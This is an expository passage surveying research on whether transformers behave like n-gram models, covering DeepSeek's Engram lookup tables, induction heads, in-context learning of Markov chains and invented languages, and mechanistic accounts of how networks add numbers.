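Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, tested how much transformers depend on similarity between contexts. They generated random n-gram models and trained transformers and counting programs on 50,000 strings sampled from each. In some of these models, every context had its own unrelated probabilities for the next symbol. In others, a shared formula computed the probabilities from vectors for the symbols, so similar contexts had similar continuations.

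The table gives the divergence between the true probabilities of whole strings and the probabilities the trained model assigns to them, where zero is a perfect match. The last column is for a small network similar to the one Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2003.

| n-gram model that produced the strings | Best counting method | Transformer | Small neural n-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 6, 16 symbols, unrelated contexts | 50.4 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
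| *n* = 6, 16 symbols, shared formula | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| *n* = 12, 256 symbols, shared formula | 89.9 | 34.0 | 11.2 |

Counting did clearly better than the transformer when contexts were unrelated. A network gains nothing from treating contexts alike if they have nothing in common, and in the first row it had to fit more than a million separate cases. With a shared formula and long contexts, the transformer did much better than counting, because most test contexts had never occurred in training. These results support the suspicion that Gemma's advantage over counting in the 700-state experiment came partly from the similarity of neighbouring states.

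The small network did best in both rows with a shared formula. It had the right context length built in, whereas the transformer had to learn which tokens to ignore. Ordinary language contains both kinds of case. Words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, but a novel's author can't be worked out from other novels.

### A table inside the network

If part of language is best stored as separate facts about particular sequences, a transformer might do better with a table of those facts. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek built such a table, called Engram, and described it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (January 2026).

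The motivation for using a table is that it could supply in one step the representation of a familiar name, which ordinary transformers take several layers to build. In an earlier analysis of how a network processes "Diana, Princess of Wales", the vector at "Wales" represented only the country in the first two layers. It represented the title "Princess of Wales" by layer 4, and did not represent Diana herself until layer 6.

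Engram first merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple", which reduces a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent. At each position, it then takes the last two tokens as one sequence and the last three as another. There are still far too many possible sequences to give each its own row in a table, so it uses hashing, a fixed calculation that turns a sequence into a row number.

In a simplified example, the tokens in the sums have codes from 0 to 200. Each whole number is its own code, the plus sign is 199 and the equals sign is 200. The first table has 101 rows, and the program finds the row for a pair (*a*, *b*) by taking the remainder of 3*a* + 5*b* after division by 101. The pair "59 =" gives 3 × 59 + 5 × 200 = 1,177, which leaves a remainder of 66, so the program reads row 66.

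Different sequences can share a row. The meaningless pair "64 197" also gives 1,177. A second table with 103 rows and the formula 7*a* + 2*b* separates them, because "59 =" leads to row 92 and "64 197" to row 18. Engram uses eight tables for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own calculation, and joins the rows it finds into one long vector. The numbers in each row are parameters, not counts, and gradient descent sets them along with the rest of the network.

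The same sequence always retrieves the same rows, even if they don't suit the rest of the text. The network therefore multiplies what it retrieves by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It computes a key **k** from the retrieved vector and compares it with its current vector **h**, after scaling both to a standard size:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = **h** · **k** / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the vectors. A score *s* of 2 gives a gate of 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Since **h** already contains information from earlier in the text, the network can suppress a row that doesn't fit. In the examples Cheng and colleagues show, the gate is high at the end of "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". But each token has eight gates, and they chose to show the ones that followed such patterns most closely.

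### How large the table should be

The networks in these experiments are mixtures of experts. Each layer has dozens of small feed-forward networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token, so most of the parameters are inactive at any given step. Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of parameters and the amount of computation fixed, and moved different shares of the inactive parameters from experts to tables.

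Networks of 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion parameters both had the lowest loss with about 20 to 25 per cent of the spare parameters in the tables. In the larger network, the loss fell from 1.7248 without tables to 1.7109, which lowers perplexity by about 1.4 per cent. With about 60 per cent in the tables, the networks did about as well as without them, and beyond that they did worse. These results suggest that looking up exact sequences helps, but can replace only a minority of the computing parameters before performance suffers.

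Cheng and colleagues then trained two networks with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 5.7 billion of its parameters in Engram tables. It scored 50.7 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 48.8 per cent for the network without tables. The difference was larger on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the scores were 55.9 and 50.9 per cent. The researchers think the tables free the early layers for other work. They found that the vectors in layer 5 of the network with tables most resembled those in about layer 12 of the other, which supports this explanation.

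### Switching the tables off

Cheng and colleagues tested what the tables contributed by setting the tables' output to zero in the trained network. The network kept only 29 per cent of its TriviaQA score, but 93 per cent of its score on C3, a test where the answer is in a passage the model reads. They conclude that the tables are the network's main store of facts, while reading depends mostly on attention.

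They also warn that the network never ran without its tables during training, so switching them off may cause errors unrelated to missing facts. For this reason, they stress only the kinds of test affected most and least. In their results, the network's TriviaQA score falls to about 15 per cent without the tables, but the network that never had tables scores 48.8 per cent. Ordinary parameters can evidently store most of these facts, and the first network probably stored them in the tables because the tables were available.

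Two released models now use this kind of table. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in the main network and 196 billion in Engram tables, about 26 per cent of the total. The model looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens at two places in the network. DeepSeek dropped a small operation from the original design that blended the retrieved vectors of neighbouring positions, because the gain didn't justify the added complexity.

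The other model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has a similar table for sequences of two and three tokens. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set both models' tables to zero in *Let the Gate Decide*. The percentages in brackets are the shares of the original scores that remained.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, facts about little-known subjects | 52.4 → 15.6 (30%) | 39.6 → 26.7 (67%) |
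| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 82.8 → 68.4 (83%) | 75.4 → 65.7 (87%) |
| CMMLU, school and professional subjects in Chinese | 89.5 → 81.4 (91%) | 88.8 → 84.3 (95%) |

The TriviaQA score falls far less here than in the January experiment. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a much larger main network and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so the better-known facts probably appeared often enough in training to be stored outside the tables as well. The large loss on PopQA fits this explanation. Without the tables, DeepSeek's answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong.

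Chen and colleagues also found that the gates are usually largest for rare sequences. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one of DeepSeek's gates was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In a sample of 115 million tokens of web text, the rows for "The" came up about half a million times and those for "Pianoplayers" at most 15 times. The model correctly answered Anthony Burgess with its normal tables, but it answered Ellen Gilchrist when the researchers severely compressed them.

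An n-gram model is most reliable for frequent sequences, because it has many examples to count. The transformer uses its table most for rare names, where there is little to generalize from, and uses it little for common phrases. How much it uses the table also depends on context. For "a good", the combined gate strength at one place in DeepSeek's network was 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

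Later designs change how the table works. Engram-Nine gave the most frequent sequences their own rows, but this did not lower the loss, according to Chen and colleagues. Lngram chooses rows by codes computed from the network's internal vectors instead of by the tokens, and it improves results with the same number of parameters. Because Lngram's table doesn't depend on exact word sequences, its success is weaker evidence than Engram's for how much counting those sequences can achieve.

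### A compressor as large as a language model

For all the tables that work well inside a transformer, the transformer determines when they are used, but the Lempel-Ziv chatbot that Shalizi proposed would have no transformer to do this.

The compression algorithm LZ78 reads through a text and cuts it into phrases, each of which is the shortest piece that isn't yet in its dictionary. It divides 011011110 into 0, 1, 10, 11 and 110. Each new phrase is an earlier phrase plus one more symbol, so the program can record it as a reference and a symbol. Sequences that recur often grow into long dictionary entries, so they take little space to store.

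The length of the compressed text then gives probabilities for the next token. If *L*(*x*) is the number of bits needed for the text so far and *L*(*xa*) the number needed once token *a* is added, the probability of *a* is

2^−(*L*(*xa*) − *L*(*x*))

A token that adds three bits has a probability of 1/8, and one that adds ten bits has a probability of about 1/1,000.

Gzip, which Delétang and colleagues used in their 2023 experiment, can refer back only to the last 32 kilobytes of text. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, about ten million times as much. A poor result for gzip therefore doesn't show how a compressor with a 350-gigabyte dictionary would perform.

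Infini-gram's results suggest that such a compressor would complete set phrases and long quotations well but have trouble with the first word of a factual answer. Like the n-gram tables, it would be unable to work out an unseen sum. A fair test would score quotations, facts and unseen sums separately, because a good average perplexity could come almost entirely from text that people repeat.

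## Whether a model can apply a pattern it first meets in the prompt

A language model can correctly use an invented name a few lines after it first appears in the prompt, whereas an n-gram program has no counts for that name. Researchers call this in-context learning, the use of a pattern given in the prompt with no change to the model's parameters. They have traced how it works in small transformers.

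### A match and a copy

An attention head is one of the weighted averages that a transformer computes side by side within a layer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads in different layers that continues a repeated sequence. Take five made-up words, each of them one token:

blik tam dro fen blik

At each position, the first head gives almost all its attention weight to the previous token, so it adds a record of that token to the current token's vector.

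| Position | Token | Predecessor on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blik | none |
| 2 | tam | blik |
| 3 | dro | tam |
| 4 | fen | dro |
| 5 | blik | fen |

The second head, the induction head, forms its query at position 5 from the current token, "blik", and compares it with keys formed from the predecessor records. Only position 2 matches. If the match scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, the exponentials are 148.4 and 1, so position 2 gets 148.4/152.4, or 97 per cent, of the weight. The head then copies the token at position 2, "tam", which raises that token's score.

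The circuit needs two layers because attention draws only on the current and earlier positions. A head in a single layer could attend to the first "blik", but the vector there contains nothing about the word after it. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer networks but not in one-layer networks.

The same parameters complete any repeated pair of tokens, much as the column rule of addition works for any digits. Olsson and colleagues define such heads using a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score. Because such a head copies rather than calculates, if the prompt contains the incorrect sum "36+59=94", it favours 94 the next time "36+59=" appears.

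To see how much in-context learning depends on these heads, the researchers measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In networks of every size with more than one layer, this gain grew sharply early in training, when induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the jump in the gain shifted to that time too. Switching off the induction heads (ablation) in small networks removed much of the gain. For large networks, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning, and they presented the claim as a hypothesis.

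Later work has weakened that hypothesis for one kind of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, switched off heads in 12 language models and tested how well the models could still perform a task from a few examples in the prompt. Performance, especially in the larger models, depended mainly on "function vector" heads, which compute a compact code for the task. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. The earlier study instead measured how much easier a text becomes to predict, which can happen without any task, so induction heads may still matter a good deal for ordinary prose.

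### Learning an unfamiliar chain

In real text, it is hard to tell whether a model found a pattern in the prompt or learned it in training. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, avoided this problem by drawing every training sequence from a different random Markov chain, usually with two or three states. A network can learn little about the next chain from earlier ones, so it has to estimate the transition probabilities from the current sequence.

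Add-one smoothing gives almost exactly the best estimate for chains whose transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, though it is too crude for English. Suppose a chain has three states and the sequence so far is 0 1 0 1 2 0 1 0. State 1 has followed each of the first three 0s, so its estimated probability of coming next is (3 + 1)/(3 + 3), or 0.67. The table compares this estimate with two simpler strategies.

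| Strategy | Next is 0 | Next is 1 | Next is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all states as equally likely | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Use how often each state has occurred | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Use what has followed the current state | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The two-layer transformers went through these strategies in order, starting with equal probabilities. They then spent a long time predicting from the frequencies of single states before moving quickly to the third strategy, which brought them close to the best possible predictions. By then the first layer gave its weight to the previous token, and the second gave weight to every token that had followed the current state. Averaging over those tokens gives the proportion of times each one followed the current state, whereas the original induction head copied only one token.

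The last change is abrupt because each layer depends on the other. A record of predecessors has no effect on the loss until the second layer uses it, and the second layer has nothing to match until the record exists. Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that learning the simpler strategy delays learning the better one. When they changed the training chains so that single-state frequencies did not help with prediction, the networks reached the third strategy sooner, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

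Estimates of how long the delay lasts differ widely. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derive a time that grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context quadruples the training needed. The theory in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), implies that doubling the context from 512 to 1,024 tokens requires only about 1.6 times as much training. Neither rate is a safe guide to a commercial language model, because both come from simplified networks trained on artificial tasks. Gibson and colleagues also report that more sophisticated training methods depart from their formula.

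### Matching longer patterns

To count in a chain of order *k*, a network has to find earlier places where the last *k* tokens also appeared. The obvious design uses *k* heads in the first layer, one for each distance back. Edelman and colleagues had reported that networks with one head per layer did no better than counting pairs of tokens, which suggested that long patterns would require many heads.

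Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov data*, trained such networks for longer and got a different result. A network with two layers and one head per layer learned chains of order 4. A network with three layers learned chains of order 8, the highest order they tried.

Part of the explanation is that each layer can double the number of tokens a vector describes. After one layer, the vector at each position can describe that token and the one before. The second layer can combine this vector with the one two positions back, which covers four tokens, and a third layer can cover eight. In a network with only attention layers, the number of layers therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of *k*. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that a standard transformer with three layers and one head per layer can represent the count for any order. That proof relies on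 layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size.

A proof of this kind shows that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them, and the experiments resolve that question only up to order 8. Longer patterns also face the same shortage of examples that limits n-gram tables. With two symbols there are 256 possible contexts of length 8, and a short prompt will repeat few of them. Exact matching then helps little, so a good predictor has to combine evidence from long and short matches.

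### New languages in the prompt

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, tested this on random artificial languages. They generated each language with a small machine of up to 12 states, similar to the two-state process that writes 1s in blocks of even length. In each state, the machine could write any of one to four symbols, and the symbol it wrote determined the next state. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from a single language and averaged about 380 symbols. None of the machines used in the tests had produced any training text.

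Transformers clearly outperformed the other network designs in the study. To find out how, the researchers compared a 12-layer transformer's predictions with those of several simpler methods over the first 100 symbols of the test prompts. Like Nguyen, they measured the distance between two predictions as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other.

| Compared with the transformer | Average distance |
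|---|---|
| Counts from the prompt, with learned weights | 0.16 |
| Smoothed 3-gram counts from the prompt | 0.21 |
| A program that infers the hidden machine from the prompt | 0.31 |
| The true probabilities of the language | 0.36 |

The closest method counts how often each symbol has occurred in the prompt overall, how often it has followed the last symbol, and how often it has followed the last two. A small network then combines the three sets of proportions. An 8-layer transformer contained heads that would supply such counts. Heads in its second and third layers gave weight to the previous token, and one in the fifth gave weight to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two. That head did not favour symbols that the machine had written in the same hidden state.

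These results are evidence against the idea that the transformer reconstructed the machine, but weaker evidence than the last two rows of the table suggest. No method can know a language after a few dozen symbols, so even an ideal learner's predictions would differ from the true probabilities early in the prompt. The program that infers the machine is just as short of data. Probes could also detect whether two positions came from the same hidden state, and they did this better using the transformer's internal activity than that of other designs. The transformer therefore held some information about the machine, but its predictions are easier to explain by counts.

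The transformer in this experiment behaves much like the n-gram model in a Markov text generator, but its counts come from the prompt, which did not exist when training ended. Its parameters store a method, learned in training, for counting and for weighing the counts. A programmer could write an n-gram program that counts in the prompt, as Zekri and colleagues did for comparison with Gemma, but gradient descent produced the transformer's method without anyone specifying it.

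The procedure also helps networks predict ordinary language. When Akyürek and colleagues built fixed heads of this kind into networks with 340 million parameters, perplexity on natural text fell by up to 6.7 per cent.

### Counting afresh or recognising a familiar source

Edelman and colleagues trained their networks on an endless supply of new chains, which *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies as a limitation. Real training text is finite, and much of it comes from recurring sources. Gibson and colleagues therefore drew every training sequence from a set of random ten-state chains fixed before training. A two-layer transformer used one of four algorithms, depending on the number of chains and the length of training.

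| | From frequencies of single states | From pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predicts each state as often as it has occurred in the prompt | Predicts whatever has followed the current state in the prompt |
| Memorising | Works out which stored chain fits the frequencies, then uses that chain's probabilities | Works out which stored chain fits the pairs, then uses that chain's probabilities |

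Memorising here means storing the transition probabilities of each chain, which the network can apply to a sequence it has never processed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network has stored two equally common chains, each with states 0 and 1. The probability that 0 leads to 1 is 0.9 in chain A and 0.2 in chain B. After a single observation of 0 leading to 1, chain A is 4.5 times as likely as chain B, so the network predicts 1 after the next 0 with probability 0.77. Counting in the prompt gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 0.67. If the source is chain A, the memorising network is closer to the true probability of 0.9 with the same evidence.

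Now suppose the text comes from a new chain in which 0 leads to 1 half the time. For every two observations, one where 0 leads to 1 and one where it doesn't, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under chain A and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 under chain B. The longer the text, the more strongly the evidence favors chain B, and the predicted probability that 0 leads to 1 settles at 0.2. Counting would settle at the correct value of 0.5.

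Gibson and colleagues found separate circuits for the four algorithms. The one that counts pairs uses an induction head. To recognise a chain from pairs, the first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The last feed-forward layer then computes probabilities from the current state and this average, called a task vector. To test this account, the researchers took the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network processed another chain's sequence. The network then predicted according to the first chain.

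The number of training chains had the largest influence on which algorithm the network ended up with.

| Chains in the training set | What happens as training continues |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network counts single states, then memorises |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | It counts single states, then pairs, and eventually memorises |
| More than about 7,000 | It counts single states, then pairs, and continues to count pairs |

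The lower limit arises because whichever circuit first predicts well receives most of the later parameter changes. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains, so the network memorises when there are few. Near 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting values ended up relying on one circuit or the other, with few in between. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the limit. Speeding up memorising, by telling the network which chain each sequence came from, raised it about tenfold.

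The upper limit seems to depend on how many chains the network can store. The limit is less certain because the researchers had to extrapolate it from training runs of limited length, and a second method put it nearer 5,000. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one layer from the network that decodes the task vector cut the limit tenfold. Neither figure applies to a large language model, because it can store far more and is trained on far more varied text.

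The task vector records which process produced the text, so it is the closest thing in this experiment to the internal model we would expect from the prediction argument. It also made the networks that memorised fail on new chains. But in the simplified circuit, a task vector long enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities of a ten-state chain also produced correct predictions for new chains, if training had included enough different chains.

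### Rules stated in words

All these patterns were in the prompt as examples. A prompt can also state a rule without an example of the result, which leaves an induction head nothing to copy. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, wrote rules for invented languages that go against common patterns in text. They were challenging a strong reading of the stochastic parrot argument, in which statistics of neighbouring words and similar surface patterns explain everything a model writes.

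They ran each rule 50 times on five models: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, which they count separately. One of the Qwen settings writes out its working first. Llama was a base model, so it had not been trained to follow instructions.

One group of prompts concerned letter pairs that are rare in English. The first asked for an ordinary story and did not mention the pairs. The second listed them but still asked for an ordinary English story. The third described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table gives the median share of the output's letter pairs that were on the list.

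| Model | Pairs not mentioned | Pairs listed, English story | Pairs to be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.002 | 0.566 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.006 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, with working | 0 | 0.021 | 0.629 |
| Qwen, without working | 0 | 0.042 | 0.396 |
| Llama | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 |

Having the pairs in the prompt clearly doesn't explain why the first four systems used them so much more in the last column. For Llama, the difference between the last two columns is small enough to be chance. The test requires little, however, because a model could do well by copying material from the prompt whenever the instruction calls for it, and induction heads copy text from the prompt.

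Another pair of rules is harder to satisfy by copying. The first required the models to add an irrelevant second verb, marked with the ending "-qw", to every main verb. The stricter second rule required the added verb to have nothing to do with the main one. Every model's paired verbs were less similar in meaning under the stricter rule, although verbs close together in English are usually related.

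The translation rules are the strongest test because they have answer keys. In one invented language, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In another, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A past-tense verb that ends in "-qw" must therefore end in "-jx" after translation, and copying the ending would move the event into the future. This was one of about 15 requirements the models had to meet at once. All the models' translations came closer to the key than random strings did, and Qwen's sometimes matched it exactly when it wrote out its working.

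A second translation task used numbers and punctuation marks, with no characters in common between the prompt and the answer. The median similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen when it wrote out its working, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Even models that could follow a complicated mapping did much worse when the answer had an unfamiliar form. Models would have this weakness if they used a collection of partial rules, but not if they followed an exact procedure.

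Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether the answers could have come from training text. They searched eight large corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated passages. They also used infini-gram to continue 12 versions of the translation prompts by counting, and in all but one case, no corpus favoured a token from the correct answer. But the training text of GPT-4o is not public, so they can't rule out that it contained something similar.

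The study is a preprint that reports the first half of a larger project, and stronger models have since replaced all those it tested. The researchers removed surrounding text partly by hand, and only for the first three systems in the table. This raised the share in the last column from 0.328 to 0.707 for OLMo and from 0.076 to 0.629 for Qwen with working. Even before this cleaning, both had used the pairs significantly more when told to. A copying error left the English-story condition with two versions of its prompt instead of three, and the corrected runs are still to come. The evidence consists only of outputs, which aren't enough to identify the mechanism that produced them.

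### Telling rules from recombined patterns

The results refute the claim that these models only continue familiar word sequences. But a model may still be combining many familiar operations, such as replacing an ending or moving a verb, and succeeding when the combination is not too strange. Every rule stated in English has familiar parts, so a single success on a new rule could come from combining those parts or from a more general ability to apply new rules.

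The tense endings can be used to test whether a model applies the stated mapping or partly copies the endings. Three endings can stand for three tenses in six ways, which makes 36 possible pairs of languages. In 6 of these pairs, every ending keeps its meaning, so copying them all gives the right answer. In 18 pairs one ending keeps its meaning, and in 12 none does. A system that applied the stated mapping exactly would do equally well on all 36 pairs, and just as well if random strings replaced the endings. If accuracy falls as more endings change their meaning, the model is relying partly on copying. The test would also require searching the training text, so the best candidates are models such as OLMo, whose developers have released that text.

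Experimenters could then repeat the exchange of task vectors with a language model, recording the internal activity that carries the mapping in one prompt and inserting it while the model processes another prompt with a different mapping. If the model uses the mapping as a rule, the endings should follow the inserted mapping for every verb, including verbs that appear in neither prompt, and the rest of the translation should stay the same.

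## How trained networks add numbers

Addition allows a closer comparison between a network and a calculator than most tasks do, because people know the right procedure and can check every answer. Researchers have traced how several trained networks add, most completely in a small network that learned only addition.

### Adding angles

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed value called the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 8 + 7 is 3. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 with a modulus of 113. Each number was a single token, so the input didn't show its digits or size. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

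The network soon got the training sums right but did very badly on sums left out of training, as a table of stored answers would. After thousands more passes through the training sums, it began to get the others right too, and ended up close to perfect. Researchers call this delayed shift from memorisation to generalisation "grokking".

The network itself changed more gradually. A circuit that could add any two of the numbers developed while the test results were still poor. Training penalized large parameters, and one general circuit needs smaller parameters than thousands of stored answers do. The penalty eventually removed the stored answers, and the test results improved sharply.

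The circuit works with angles. For a modulus *P* and a whole number *k*, called the frequency, the angle for a number *a* is

*A* = 360° × *k* × *a* / *P*

The network represents the number by the cosine and sine of this angle. School trigonometry gives the cosine and sine for the sum of two angles:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

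Each possible answer, with angle *C*, then gets the score

cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when *C* equals *A* + *B*. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract the modulus, because a full turn leaves an angle unchanged.

With a modulus of 12 and a frequency of 1, each step is 30°, so 8 has an angle of 240° and 7 has an angle of 210°. The cosines are −0.5 and −0.866, and the sines are −0.866 and −0.5. The first formula gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, which is the angle for 3.

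With only one frequency, a small error could change the answer, since 4 scores 0.87. A second frequency helps because it puts the numbers in a different order around the circle. The table shows the sum of the scores for frequencies of 1 and 5.

| Possible answer to 8 + 7 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
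| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With a modulus of 113, the closest wrong answers on any single circle score 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies. It failed when the researchers removed those five, but removing the other frequencies did little harm.

Like a calculator, this network has a rule that covers every input in its domain. But it has no digits or columns, and no token for 113 or any larger number, so nobody could extend it by adding more copies of the same part.

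### The pizza and a shared abstract algorithm

The trigonometric formulas multiply a value from one number by a value from the other. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that some networks instead start by averaging the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies in the direction (*A* + *B*)/2, and its distance from the centre is the absolute value of cos((*A* − *B*)/2).

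With a modulus of 12, the midpoint of 8 and 7 is at 225°. Doubling this gives 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, so the answer is again 3. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45°, which also doubles to 90°. The midpoints of pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza. The researchers called this method the pizza and the multiplying method the clock.

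The pizza method cannot use a circle when the two numbers are opposite each other on it, as 8 and 2 are on a circle of 12, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The clock method does not have this weakness. With 113 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and the network then needs its other circles. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the methods apart by checking whether the network's scores depended on the distance between the two numbers. Networks whose attention could only take a plain average learned the pizza method.

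McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods carry out one abstract algorithm, which they relate to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, any number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 5. The number 8 has remainders 2 and 3, and the number 4 has remainders 1 and 4. Adding the remainders for 3 gives 3, which leaves 0 when divided by 3. Adding the remainders for 5 gives 7, which leaves 2 when divided by 5. The only number from 0 to 14 with remainders 0 and 2 is 12, the sum of 8 and 4.

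Because 113 is prime, it can't be split exactly in this way. The researchers say that each frequency instead sorts the numbers into approximate groups, and that combining several groupings leaves one answer. This describes well what the clock and pizza methods have in common, but they get their partial answers by different steps, and only one has trouble with opposite numbers. Whether they count as one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is, and the same issue comes up with large models.

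### Neurons that respond to ranges, remainders and digits

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the addition circuit in four language models that had not been specially trained on arithmetic. They focused on Meta's Llama3-8B, which has a single token for every number up to 1,000. The problems used numbers up to 300.

The researchers tested which components mattered by giving the model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replacing one component's output with its output on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". A component is important if the swap makes the original answer, 158, less likely or the other problem's answer, 38, more likely. For addition, six attention heads and the feed-forward layers were enough. Three of the heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign, where the feed-forward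 layers in the second half of the network produce the answer.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, report a similar division of labour in GPT-NeoX-20B, with numbers up to 520. They applied the network's final output step to the vectors in earlier layers to see which token each layer would predict. The correct answer began to appear around layers 35 to 40 of 44, or as early as layer 26 for sums up to 99. This method can miss information that an earlier layer holds in another form, so the calculation may start earlier than these results suggest.

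A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of a feed-forward layer. It is active for certain inputs, and it then raises the scores of certain tokens. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for each operation. They plotted each neuron's activity for all pairs of numbers. These are four of the addition neurons.

| When the neuron is most active | Tokens it raises most |
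|---|---|
| The answer is in a range around 250 to 270 | 250 to 259 |
| The answer has a 6 in the tens place | 164, 163, 464, 363 and similar numbers |
| Either number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 | Mostly numbers that end in 2 |
| The first or the second number is small | No clear group |

The last neuron seems to supply information to later layers instead of directly raising an answer's score. A program matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one pattern of this kind, counting a match when at least 60 per cent of the examples overlapped. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". No single neuron determines the answer, but together the neurons usually give the right token the highest score.

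To test this, the researchers switched off all the neurons that matched one pattern. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from all the patterns that fitted a given problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of other arithmetic neurons. The patterns predict which problems will suffer when neurons are switched off, so they are more than labels people have given the neurons.

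The researchers report that the circuit accounts for 96 per cent of the model's performance, averaged over the four operations. They measured the right token's score as a share of the highest score, which can be close to 100 per cent even when the model's answer is wrong. They also selected only problems that the model had answered correctly, so the figure does not cover its errors.

The model's failures are harder to explain. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. The model therefore seems to fail because its rules respond too weakly to some inputs they should cover, not because it has too few rules.

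Pythia-6.9B showed no delayed switch like that of the modular network. In the copies its developers saved throughout training, its heuristics built up gradually. Removing them destroyed accuracy even in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic reasonably well. Text from the web contains many common sums and many other things to predict, so one general circuit may never have been able to replace the heuristics.

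### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe three language models of similar size as adding in a way much closer to the modular network's. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Similar models differed in accuracy between the two studies, which shows how much measured accuracy depends on the test.

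| Model | Sums of numbers from 0 to 300 (Nikankin and colleagues) | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99 (Kantamneni and Tegmark) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23% | 80.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 77.2% |
| Llama3-8B / Llama3.1-8B | 97% | 98.0% |

The higher scores come partly from the smaller numbers and partly from the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark put an instruction before each sum because the models did considerably worse with the sum alone.

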